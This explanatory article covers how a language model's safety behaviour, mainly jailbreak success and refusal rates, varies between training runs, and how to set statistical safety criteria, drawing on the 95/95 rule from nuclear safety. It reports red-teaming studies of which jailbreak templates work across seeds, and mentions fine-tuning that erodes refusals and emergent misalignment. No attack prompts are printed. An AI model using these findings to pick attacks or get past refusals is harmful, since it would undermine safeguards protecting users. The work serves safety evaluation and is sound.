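# Setting safety criteria for AI systems whose properties vary across training runs

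## What varies between training runs, and what a safety criterion applies to

A safety criterion for an AI system is a testable requirement on its behaviour. For example, a criterion might require a language model to comply with no more than a given share of harmful requests. Developers usually check the requirement on one trained model. But training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data with the same settings can behave differently, and one might meet the criterion when the other would not.

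Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, observed this in small language models with one billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training). They tried 91 templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs with the same data and safety training, so testers who had found the best template for one model would usually not have had the best one for the other.

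Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, which produces the base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The recipe is everything the developer fixes in advance (data, architecture, settings, order of stages), and a training run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, which is what developers test and deploy. A checkpoint saved during a run is called a snapshot. The seed is a number from which the computer generates a run's controlled randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

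A training recipe can be seen as defining a range of possible models, of which each run produces one. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) made this point early, for a legal readership, in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*. In their invented example of a credit-scoring system, repeated training gives each applicant a spread of scores. Where two applicants' spreads overlap, some of the models distinguish between them and others do not. They argued that legal scholars had looked at the errors of single finished models and so had overlooked whether the process that produced the model was sound.

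### Four sources of spread

The most visible source of variation is the sampling of answers. A deployed model usually draws each next word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, under different temperatures and sampling seeds. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and compliance. The weights stayed the same, so this variation is within one checkpoint, and a tester can reduce its effect on a measured rate by collecting more answers. If a checkpoint complies with 10% of attacks, a test with 1,000 answers, each to a separately drawn prompt, has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, the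 standard error falls to 0.3 points.

Sampling more answers from one model does not reduce the variation from post-training, because each post-training run produces different weights. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the seed sets only the order in which the model sees the training examples. When developers also use reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own sampled answers, which adds another source of randomness.

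Every later stage of training builds on the pretrained model. In the same experiments, a pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text.

Recipe changes are decisions by the developer, such as using a new data filter or a larger model. They belong on the list because they move the centre of the range, and may change its width, between the tested model and the deployed model. It is not always obvious what counts as a change. Partway through their project, Chang and colleagues changed how the post-training computation was split across processors, only to save time, and left the data and training settings alone. Before adopting the new arrangement, they set tolerances and then compared models made both ways. In the later comparison of twelve pairs, no refusal rate on any prompt source moved by more than 2.3 points. A developer who wants to call two runs "the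 same recipe" after changing hardware or software needs some check of this kind.

### Why the same seed does not give the same model

Although the seed generates the randomness, using the same seed every time does not remove the spread on ordinary training hardware, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. On a calculator that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

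Developers train these models on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums into pieces and combine the partial results. Some operations add the pieces in whatever order the parallel threads finish. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists software's automatic selection among algorithms as another source of variation. Many basic operations repeat exactly on a single device, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two generations of GPU won't necessarily use the same routine.

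Such errors are tiny, but training amplifies them. Chang and colleagues started three pretraining runs from identical weights with the same seed. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed, by a few parts in a million overall. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. They also completed one full rerun, and the distance between its final weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Models with the same seed were only slightly more similar in which jailbreaks worked on them than models with different seeds. However, repeating the much shorter post-training stage with the same base model and seed produced two models that behaved almost identically.

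Developers can force the sums into a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4, a large model whose training system is deterministic from end to end. Determinism helps with audits because a second party could in principle reproduce the exact checkpoint. It does not narrow the range of models the recipe can produce, since a run with another seed, or with a few documents added to the data, is still a new draw from that range.

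### A nested model of the spread

Pretraining and post-training are nested: several post-training runs can start from one base model, but each post-training run has only one base model behind it. For a fixed recipe, let $X_{ij}$ be the safety property of interest, say the attack success rate, for the checkpoint that comes from post-training run $j$ on pretraining run $i$. Then

$$X_{ij} = \mu + B_i + W_{ij}$$

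Here $\mu$ is the recipe's mean over all the runs it could produce. $B_i$ is the effect of the pretraining run, which all checkpoints built on that base model share, and $W_{ij}$ is the effect of the particular post-training run. Both effects have mean zero. The variance of $B_i$ is $\sigma_B^2$, the spread between base models, and the variance of $W_{ij}$ is $\sigma_W^2$, the spread between post-training runs on one base model. If the two effects are independent, the total variance for a checkpoint drawn at random from the recipe is $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2$.

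Changing the recipe shifts $\mu$. Sampling affects only measurement. The tester sees $X_{ij}$ plus an error from using a finite number of prompts and answers, which makes runs look more different than they are. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier tens of thousands of times and estimated that, for fully trained networks, the variance in test scores was about 20 times the variance in true accuracy.

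Two checkpoints on the same base model share $B_i$, which cancels when a tester compares them, so their difference has variance $2\sigma_W^2$. A developer who repeats only post-training therefore learns about $\sigma_W$ and nothing about $\sigma_B$, however many repeats there are. But post-training is the stage a developer has enough compute to repeat. At one billion parameters, Chang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to post-train a model and about 745 to pretrain one. They used several pretraining runs per recipe from an earlier public release, and attributed 49% of the variance in how often models broke to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to post-training, all with wide margins of error. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) used the same general design earlier, providing repeated trainings of the text model BERT and a statistical method that accounts for chance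 in pretraining, fine-tuning and the choice of test examples.

Cooper and colleagues question whether runs can legitimately be treated as random draws. They distinguish randomness that follows the laws of probability, such as a seeded shuffle, from variation due to hardware and software, which is not guaranteed to follow them. The same-seed reruns are mildly reassuring, because hardware noise there produced models about as varied as new seeds did. But those reruns cover only three pretraining runs of one small architecture, and on a different system the noise could well shift results consistently in one direction.

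### Unit criteria and process criteria

A unit criterion is a requirement on one particular checkpoint, such as $X_{ij} \le L$ for a limit $L$. A process criterion is a requirement on the whole range of models that a recipe can produce, such as a probability of at least 95% that $X_{ij} \le L$. Neither implies the other, because a good recipe will occasionally produce a bad checkpoint and a poor recipe will occasionally produce a good one. Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which one image classifier could pass a fairness threshold from US legal practice while another, trained with the same procedure and even the same seed, failed it.

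*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem in the statistical literature closest to this distinction. A practitioner trains several classifiers in the same way, can release only one, and wants to know how well it represents the training process. The method compares the candidate's outputs with the pooled outputs of all the runs. A safety assessment needs more than this comparison, because a checkpoint that differs from the other runs may be safer than they are.

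One objection to process criteria is that only the deployed checkpoint needs to pass, because the models that other runs might have produced never reach users and so harm nobody. This objection is correct when the tester can measure the property well on the finished checkpoint, and the developer deploys exactly that checkpoint and never replaces it. A process criterion would then add cost and could block a model that is demonstrably fine.

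Those conditions often fail. Developers retrain as new data arrives, and a pass for the old checkpoint does not carry over to its successor. Chang and colleagues suggest that even a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, meaning a fresh search for attacks that work. Developers also apply evidence from one run to another without retraining a product. They may choose a safety method based on trials with other checkpoints, or compare two datasets by training one model on each. In the same experiments, comparing one model per recipe ranked two recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of six models per recipe. Any argument that a method will work on one run because it worked on another depends on an assumption about how much runs vary, whether or not that assumption is stated.

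When a regulator or company board must decide whether a training run may start, no checkpoint exists yet, so it can only judge the range of models that the plan is likely to produce.

Some properties are also hard to measure on the finished checkpoint. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a test of ten thousand. It may show up in the usage records of earlier models trained with the same recipe, but the developer has to know how much runs differ before relying on those records.

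When a developer selects the checkpoint with the lowest measured attack success rate, that measurement tends to understate the true rate. Suppose a developer trains ten checkpoints that all have a true attack success rate of 10%, tests each with 1,000 answers and releases the one with the lowest score. On average, that score will be about 8.5%, by luck. Jordan found the same effect in image classifiers, where the best quarter of runs on one half of a test set were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Testing the selected checkpoint again on fresh prompts corrects the estimate, so a developer who holds back some prompts can still apply a unit criterion after selection. The correction applies only to what the second test measures. Jordan also found real differences between runs when the data in use differ from the training data, as they usually do for a model under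 attack.

### The four parts of a criterion

A complete process criterion has four parts: a property, a limit, a coverage and a confidence. The property is the quantity under test, and its definition has to include the prompts, the sampling settings and the method of judging answers, because these can decide the outcome. Chang and colleagues measured an average non-refusal rate of 53% with an automatic judge, but a correction based on human labels lowered it to 28%. With a limit of 40%, the judging method alone would have decided whether the average model passed.

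The limit is the worst acceptable value of the property. Coverage is the share of runs that must meet the limit, and it is meaningful only if the criterion specifies whether those are new training runs from scratch or new post-training runs on an existing base model. Confidence applies to the test, which uses a finite number of runs. At 95% confidence, the test would wrongly pass a recipe that falls short of the required coverage at most 5% of the time. A unit criterion doesn't need a coverage level, but it still needs a confidence level, because sampling leaves even a single checkpoint's rate uncertain.

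In an invented example, a training recipe gives a mean attack success rate of 10%, and the limit is 20%. A full criterion could be that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the checkpoints from new training runs of this recipe have an attack success rate of no more than 20% on the stated prompts, settings and judge. Because a rate cannot fall below zero, a mean of 10% implies that fewer than half of the runs exceed 20%, but any stronger claim needs information about the spread.

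## How much safety behaviour differs between runs

To measure how much runs differ, researchers have to train a model several times with the same recipe. They did this with ordinary classifiers before they did it with models trained to refuse. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other data, and which one the developer gets is arbitrary because they all do equally well on the ordinary test.

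D'Amour and colleagues contrasted underspecification with a more familiar problem, a misleading clue in the training data, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. Any model that does well on such data has to use the ink, so repeated runs would share the defect. In an underspecified procedure, the defects differ from run to run. To detect this, they changed only the seed or a similarly arbitrary choice, then gave the models stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one behaviour. They reported evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing. McCoy and colleagues had reported a similar result for the language model BERT in 2019, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, where models with similar test scores differed widely in how they generalised.

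A jailbreak test is a stress test in this sense, because its prompts differ from the requests on which the model learned to refuse.

### Which jailbreaks work

Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a jailbreak result reflects the training data or only the particular pretraining run. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models with three pretraining runs, differing only in their seed, for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text with its filtering and mixing choices. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training under two seeds, producing 150 models of one billion parameters. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge marked every answer as a refusal or not. A model's profile is its set of non-refusal rates, one per prompt.

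They compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts. But 20 answers give only a rough rate. For a prompt that works half the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. After an adjustment for the smaller samples, this agreement gives the model's reliability, $\rho$. The corrected correlation between models $a$ and $b$ is

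$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

As a hypothetical example, if two profiles correlate at 0.81 and each has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9.

The table gives the main results of Chang and colleagues for three kinds of pair.

| | Same base model, new post-training seed | Same data recipe, new pretraining seed | Different data recipe |
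|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation between profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and also do so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Cases where one template leads another by 10–20 points on one model and trails it on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

The square of the correlation between two profiles is the share of the variation between prompts in one that the other accounts for. This is about 97% for a new post-training seed, 66% for a new pretraining seed and 61% for a different data recipe. So most of the difference comes with the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

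Any two models will agree to some extent, since nearly all of them refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest templates. For the 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request, Chang and colleagues removed this shared part by subtracting the average effect of each template and each request. The gap in correlation between pairs with the same base model and pairs with only the same data recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the difference between runs is therefore in how they respond to specific combinations of template and request, which a tester could not predict from a template's average strength.

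On the main data recipe, reruns with the same pretraining seed correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. The researchers also trained two base models that copied only the starting weights or only the data order of an earlier run. Pairs that shared one of these correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. At least on this hardware, a developer cannot expect to reproduce the same weaknesses by reusing the starting weights or the data order.

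The ranking of attacks also changes more with a new pretraining seed than with a new post-training seed. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs with a new post-training seed, compared with 27% of pairs with a new pretraining seed. Each template's score comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of this disagreement is noise, including some of it between models that share a base model.

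Jailbreaks can carry over between runs. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run of the same data recipe. Jailbreaks from an old run are therefore still a hard test for a new one, but they will probably miss some of the attacks that work best on the new run. A developer who reuses old prompts can estimate how often those prompts succeed, but cannot make a claim about the strongest attack.

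### How often jailbreaks work

A limit on the attack success rate applies to an average over prompts. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in that average to the data recipe (95% interval 12–70%), 32% to the base model (16–59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11–37%). The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three sources is uncertain, but none of them looks negligible.

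The rate and the pattern of non-refusals behave differently partly because a correlation ignores the overall level. If one model's non-refusal rate is ten points higher than another's on every prompt, their profiles still correlate perfectly. Two models can also each fail on 10% of prompts without sharing a single failure. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels much of the difference between pretraining runs, since each run is weaker than its siblings on some prompts and stronger on others. A data recipe that makes models slightly more compliant on all prompts shifts the average but barely changes the pattern. The post-training seed seems to have a similar effect. It barely changes which prompts get past refusal but accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the rate, so it probably shifts the non-refusal rate on many prompts slightly in the same direction.

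A single model's non-refusal rate estimates the mean for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 points on the judge's scale. This is about as large as the spread between the 25 data recipes, whose means have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Averaging over three base models, each post-trained once, lowers the standard error to 3.44 / √3, or 1.99 points.

Three post-training runs on one base model would help much less. Within a data recipe, the base model accounts for 32 / (32 + 19), or about 63%, of the variance. If the same split holds on the judge's scale, the standard error for three post-training runs on one base model is

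$$3.44 \times \sqrt{0.63 + \frac{0.37}{3}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

so the effective number of runs is only about 1.3.

The invented example has a mean attack success rate of 10% and a limit of 20%. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the limit would be 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and about one run in 550 would exceed it if the runs followed a bell curve. This estimate takes its standard deviation from models that the judge scored at 53% on average, and the spread around a mean of 10% could be quite different. Three pretraining runs per data recipe are also too few to confirm that the results follow a bell curve.

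The experiment also covered only one family of pretraining runs and one post-training method, and no model had more than one billion parameters. The judge missed many refusals. To check it, Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. Before correction for noise, the gap in correlation between pairs with and without a shared base model was 0.156 with the human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers. The gap also appeared when they replaced the safety data with other public datasets. The finding about patterns therefore looks fairly robust within this family, but the figures for rates depend more on the judge.

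### Fine-tuning and sampling

Many developers don't pretrain a model but fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how fine-tuning affects refusals. They fine-tuned two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions. For each combination of model and dataset, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests. The harmfulness score was the share of requests the model fulfilled.

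Fine-tuning raised the score in every combination regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, the smaller model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through one dataset. If the acceptance limit had been 0.78, the model would have passed with one of these seeds and failed with the other.

Some of this gap probably comes from randomness in sampling answers, which adds to the seed effect when the temperature is above zero. For a rate near 0.78, a test with 440 answers has a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points. If five measurements differed only by that error, they would span about 4.6 points on average. The 9-point gap is about twice that, but it is the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so it is likely to overstate the typical gap.

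The seed also affected comparisons between test conditions. For the smaller model, a higher sampling temperature always raised the average score over the five seeds, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

These results need not conflict with the near-identical profiles that Chang and colleagues found after a new post-training seed, because Fraser and colleagues measured the rate, which can change while the pattern stays the same. Fraser and colleagues' training data also contained nothing about refusing, whereas Chang and colleagues' post-training included safety examples, which may have kept refusal behaviour stable.

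Larsen's repeated tests of single checkpoints are a useful baseline for such comparisons because they measure how much results vary without retraining. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, the verdict changed between repeats for 5–12% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributed this to rounding on GPUs and noise in the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes came from the judge alone.

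Some topics had more changes than others. In the model Larsen examined most closely, 89% of copyright requests had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A test with many borderline requests will therefore give noisier results than one with clear-cut requests, even on the same checkpoint.

Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall rate, so they matter most for claims about individual requests and for small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 sampling seeds, with the most variation on two tests that had only 30 and 40 questions. A safety test of that size could not detect the differences between runs that Chang and colleagues measured.

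### Outlying runs and two-peaked results

A standard deviation describes the spread well when most runs lie near the mean and the rest tail off evenly, but some recipes occasionally produce a run that is much worse than the others. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) looked for such outliers among 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. They found two, both at the largest size. In both runs, the training loss (the prediction error that training reduces) spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly.

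The other runs had similar accuracy but often answered individual multiple-choice questions differently. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As with jailbreaks, the average varied less between runs than the individual results did. These were base models without safety training, so the outliers were less capable but not necessarily less safe.

A developer can see a spike in the training loss and discard the run. If discarding such runs is a fixed rule, it is part of the training recipe, and a process criterion should apply to the runs that pass the screening. Screening early is harder. The weights of the two outliers began to develop in unusual ways long before their accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final performance only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

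Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar problem when fine-tuning models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After several weeks of interpreting small differences between versions of their data, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The weak run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. All three runs still reasoned in Greek, so changing the seed can damage one property without affecting another. The researchers thought this looked more like an occasional failure than ordinary random variation, although three runs are far too few to estimate how often it happens.

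In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained enough runs to see how results were distributed across them. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general method and one of runs that had not.

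They found the same shape in a language model with half a billion parameters. Because pretraining it repeatedly would have cost too much, they gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights and continued training with 80 different seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25%, the score for guessing. When the share of questions was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better. The training loss did not form two clusters, so a developer could not have detected the split from the loss alone.

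In a third experiment, the example questions were consistent with two grammatical rules. Most of the larger models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, while some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

A strict pass-or-fail score can create two clusters out of small differences, but the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answers. These results concern capabilities and grammar, and it is uncertain whether refusal behaves the same way.

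If it did, many more runs could exceed a safety limit even if the mean stayed the same. Suppose that in the invented example nine runs in ten have an attack success rate of 5% and one in ten has a rate of 55%. The mean is still 10%, but one run in ten now exceeds the limit of 20%, compared with one in 550 under the bell curve. The runs would therefore fail a requirement that 95% of them meet the limit. Yet a developer who trained five runs would have a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of seeing no bad run, and in that case would estimate the mean at 5%.

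Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a natural place to look for two clusters in safety behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether changing the learning schedule of one such fine-tune would lead to a different outcome. None of the strong runs had better overall alignment at a similar or lower training loss, which is weak evidence against a second, safer cluster in that setting. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and the evaluation. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the seed, so both are better evidence about changes to the training recipe than about variation between runs.

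### Larger models

There is some evidence that larger models vary less. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the PolyPythias runs to study when models learn simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to continue a repeated sequence. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds did, though at different points in training. Likewise, the data mix that split Zhao and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model into two clusters did not split their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

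*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions became more alike at the very start of training, then diverged as the models learned to use context. In the last phase, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models' hardly did. For rare words, however, predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Jailbreak prompts are often unusual text, so they may be where predictions differ most between seeds, but Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this.

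Other results suggest the opposite. In the grammar experiment of Zhao and colleagues, models with three layers formed a single cluster at about 70%, while models with six layers split between 0% and 100%. The smaller models lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. A larger model can therefore be more consistent within a run but less predictable between runs. The two PolyPythias outliers also occurred at the largest size in that collection. For jailbreaks, the gap in correlation that Chang and colleagues measured on their main data recipe was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the gap at one billion is still large.

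Researchers rarely repeat pretraining for models above one billion parameters because it is expensive. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved 21 snapshots per run. They wanted to find out how large a difference between two datasets or settings must be to exceed the variation between seeds. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that performance on unfamiliar data can vary substantially between runs even at larger sizes. But the benchmarks covered capabilities such as general knowledge and coding, and Chang and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies with several pretraining seeds included a model trained to refuse.

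Each of the ten runs took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, for a total of 150,000. At that rate, the 75 pretraining runs in Chang and colleagues' design would take more than 1.1 million GPU-hours at seven billion parameters, before any post-training. Even three runs of a single recipe would take 45,000 GPU-hours. Developers of much larger models can repeat only the post-training, which leaves out the variation between base models, or extrapolate from small pretraining runs, which requires an assumption about how the spread changes with model size.

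## Limits on one property: worst case and statistical coverage

The strictest process criterion requires every run that the recipe could produce to have $X \le L$, where $X$ is the safety property and $L$ is the limit. To show this, a developer needs an upper bound on $X$ that is no higher than $L$. An attack success rate, for example, cannot exceed 100%, but that bound is too high to show that every run meets a limit of 20%.

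Chip designers use a rule of this kind. Manufacturing makes some transistors slightly faster or slower than intended, so the factory supplies models of the extremes, which designers call process corners. Most chips combine two types of transistor, which gives four corners: both types fast, both slow, and the two mixed cases. Designers simulate the circuit at each corner, usually also at the highest and lowest permitted voltage and temperature, and the circuit has to work in every combination.

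This works because a few measurable quantities describe most of the variation, and a circuit usually performs worst when those quantities are at their extremes. The factory can also measure finished wafers and reject any outside the range. But factories commonly place the corners about three standard deviations from the typical value, so the worst case in chip design is partly statistical.

Training has no equivalent of a corner, because seeds have no useful order and no seed is an extreme that a developer could test in place of the others. A developer also can't test every seed, since a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and rounding on GPUs can produce different models from the same seed.

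Some bounds hold for every training run because they don't depend on the weights. A model with no access to a payment system cannot make payments, whatever its seed. No one has a useful bound of this kind for properties that do depend on the weights, such as how often a model refuses.

If a developer instead trains several runs and treats the worst result as the worst case, a later run may still be worse. After $n$ independent runs, the next run is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n + 1$, so it is the worst with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability is 25% after three runs and 1.7% after 59. The expected worst value also rises with the number of runs. In the invented example, where the mean attack success rate is 10%, suppose the runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The worst of three runs would then average 11.7%, the worst of ten 13.1% and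 the worst of a thousand 16.5%.

### Requiring a share of runs to pass

A developer who cannot show that all runs meet the limit can instead show that a large share do. The simplest test is to train $n$ independent runs and accept the recipe only if all $n$ meet the limit.

Let $p$ be the required coverage. If exactly a share $p$ of all possible runs meets the limit, the probability that $n$ independent runs all do so is $p^n$. If the true share is lower than $p$, the probability is lower too. So a recipe that falls short of the required coverage passes the test with a probability of at most $p^n$, and the confidence is

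$$C = 1 - p^n$$

Solving for the number of runs gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln p}$$

At 95% confidence, this means 29 runs for 90% coverage, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than raising the coverage. When both are 95%, raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of runs from 59 to 90, while raising the coverage to 99% increases it to 299.

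Samuel Wilks published the underlying method in 1941. According to *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), he was responding to Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, who wanted a statistical version of the tolerance intervals used to accept or reject manufactured items. Wilks proved that the highest value in a sample can serve as an upper limit for a stated share of the population, whatever the shape of the distribution. Checking that the highest of 59 results is below $L$ is the same as checking that all 59 are, which is the test described above.

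The formula also gives the coverage that a developer can claim from $n$ clean runs, $p = (1 - C)^{1/n}$. The table shows that good recipes sometimes fail the test.

| Runs, all within the limit | Share of all runs shown to meet the limit, at 95% confidence | Chance that a recipe with 1% bad runs gets through without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 3 | 37% | 97% |
| 5 | 55% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
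| 29 | 90% | 75% |
| 59 | 95% | 55% |
| 299 | 99% | 5% |

Three clean runs therefore show only that at least 37% of runs are clean. The true share may well be much higher, but three runs cannot rule out a recipe in which most runs fail.

A recipe with only 1% bad runs meets a 95% requirement, yet it fails the 59-run test 45% of the time. Training more runs and allowing some failures reduces this risk. Mendizábal Sanz gives 93 runs if the second-highest result serves as the limit, which allows one failure, and 124 if the third-highest does, which allows two. The same recipe would pass these tests about 76% and 87% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. Someone who plans 59 runs, sees a failure and then extends the test to 93 has given a bad recipe two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

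A weaker claim, that the next run has a 95% chance of being below the highest so far, needs fewer runs, in this case 19. That probability is an average over all the samples of 19 that the developer might have drawn, including some that happened to be mild. Mendizábal Sanz recommends that regulators keep coverage and confidence separate, because combining them into one probability is generally less strict.

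If a run has to meet several limits, 95% coverage for each limit does not guarantee 95% coverage for all of them together. With ten properties, as few as half of the runs might meet all ten limits, if a different 5% failed each one. The remedy is to divide each property by its limit and use the highest ratio as a single measure. A run meets every limit when this ratio is below 1, so 59 runs are again enough for 95% coverage of all the limits together.

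All these numbers depend on the runs being independent, so 59 post-training runs on one base model do not count as 59 independent runs of the whole recipe.

### The 95/95 rule in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have moved from a worst-case rule to a statistical one. US rules from 1974 covered accidents in which a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. Knowledge of these accidents was limited, so the rules prescribed very pessimistic assumptions. Analysts compared a single calculated result with the limit. Mendizábal Sanz, who works for Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that nobody had quantified the pessimism of these assumptions and that regulators assumed it was sufficient.

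A revision in 1989 also allowed realistic calculations, provided that analysts estimated the uncertainty and showed compliance with "a high level of probability". The rule did not specify that probability, but a guide published the same year set it at 95%, without setting a confidence level. The German company GRS then applied Wilks's method to the original simulation programs. As the method spread, regulators began to require both a coverage level and a confidence level, usually 95% for each (the 95/95 rule).

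*A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes one such requirement. There must be at least a 95% probability, at a stated confidence, that the metal cladding around the fuel does not exceed 1,200 °C. To check this with Wilks's method, analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution. They then simulate the loss-of-coolant accident 59 times, drawing a new value for each input every time, and compare the highest cladding temperature from all the runs with 1,200 °C.

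These runs simulate an accident that the analysts assume has already happened, so the rule transfers less well to AI than it appears to. The 95% refers to the uncertain inputs of that accident. If the calculated temperature has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance for an operating reactor is far smaller because the accident itself is rare. A trained model has no such extra protection unless the developer adds some, so the same rule would accept a training recipe in which one model in 20 exceeds the limit in ordinary use. However, a training run produces an actual model that the developer can test, while a simulation may misrepresent the reactor.

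With so few runs, the estimated limit also tends to be too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the highest of 59 results tends to be well above the true 95th percentile. For a bell curve, their estimate with Wilks's formula was 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, while the true value is 1.645. *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method* compared the formula with a much larger set of simulations for one reactor design. The limit from the formula was nearly 100 °C too high, even with the version that uses the third-highest result. This error is on the safe side for a regulator, but it means that a developer's recipe has to be clearly better than required to pass reliably.

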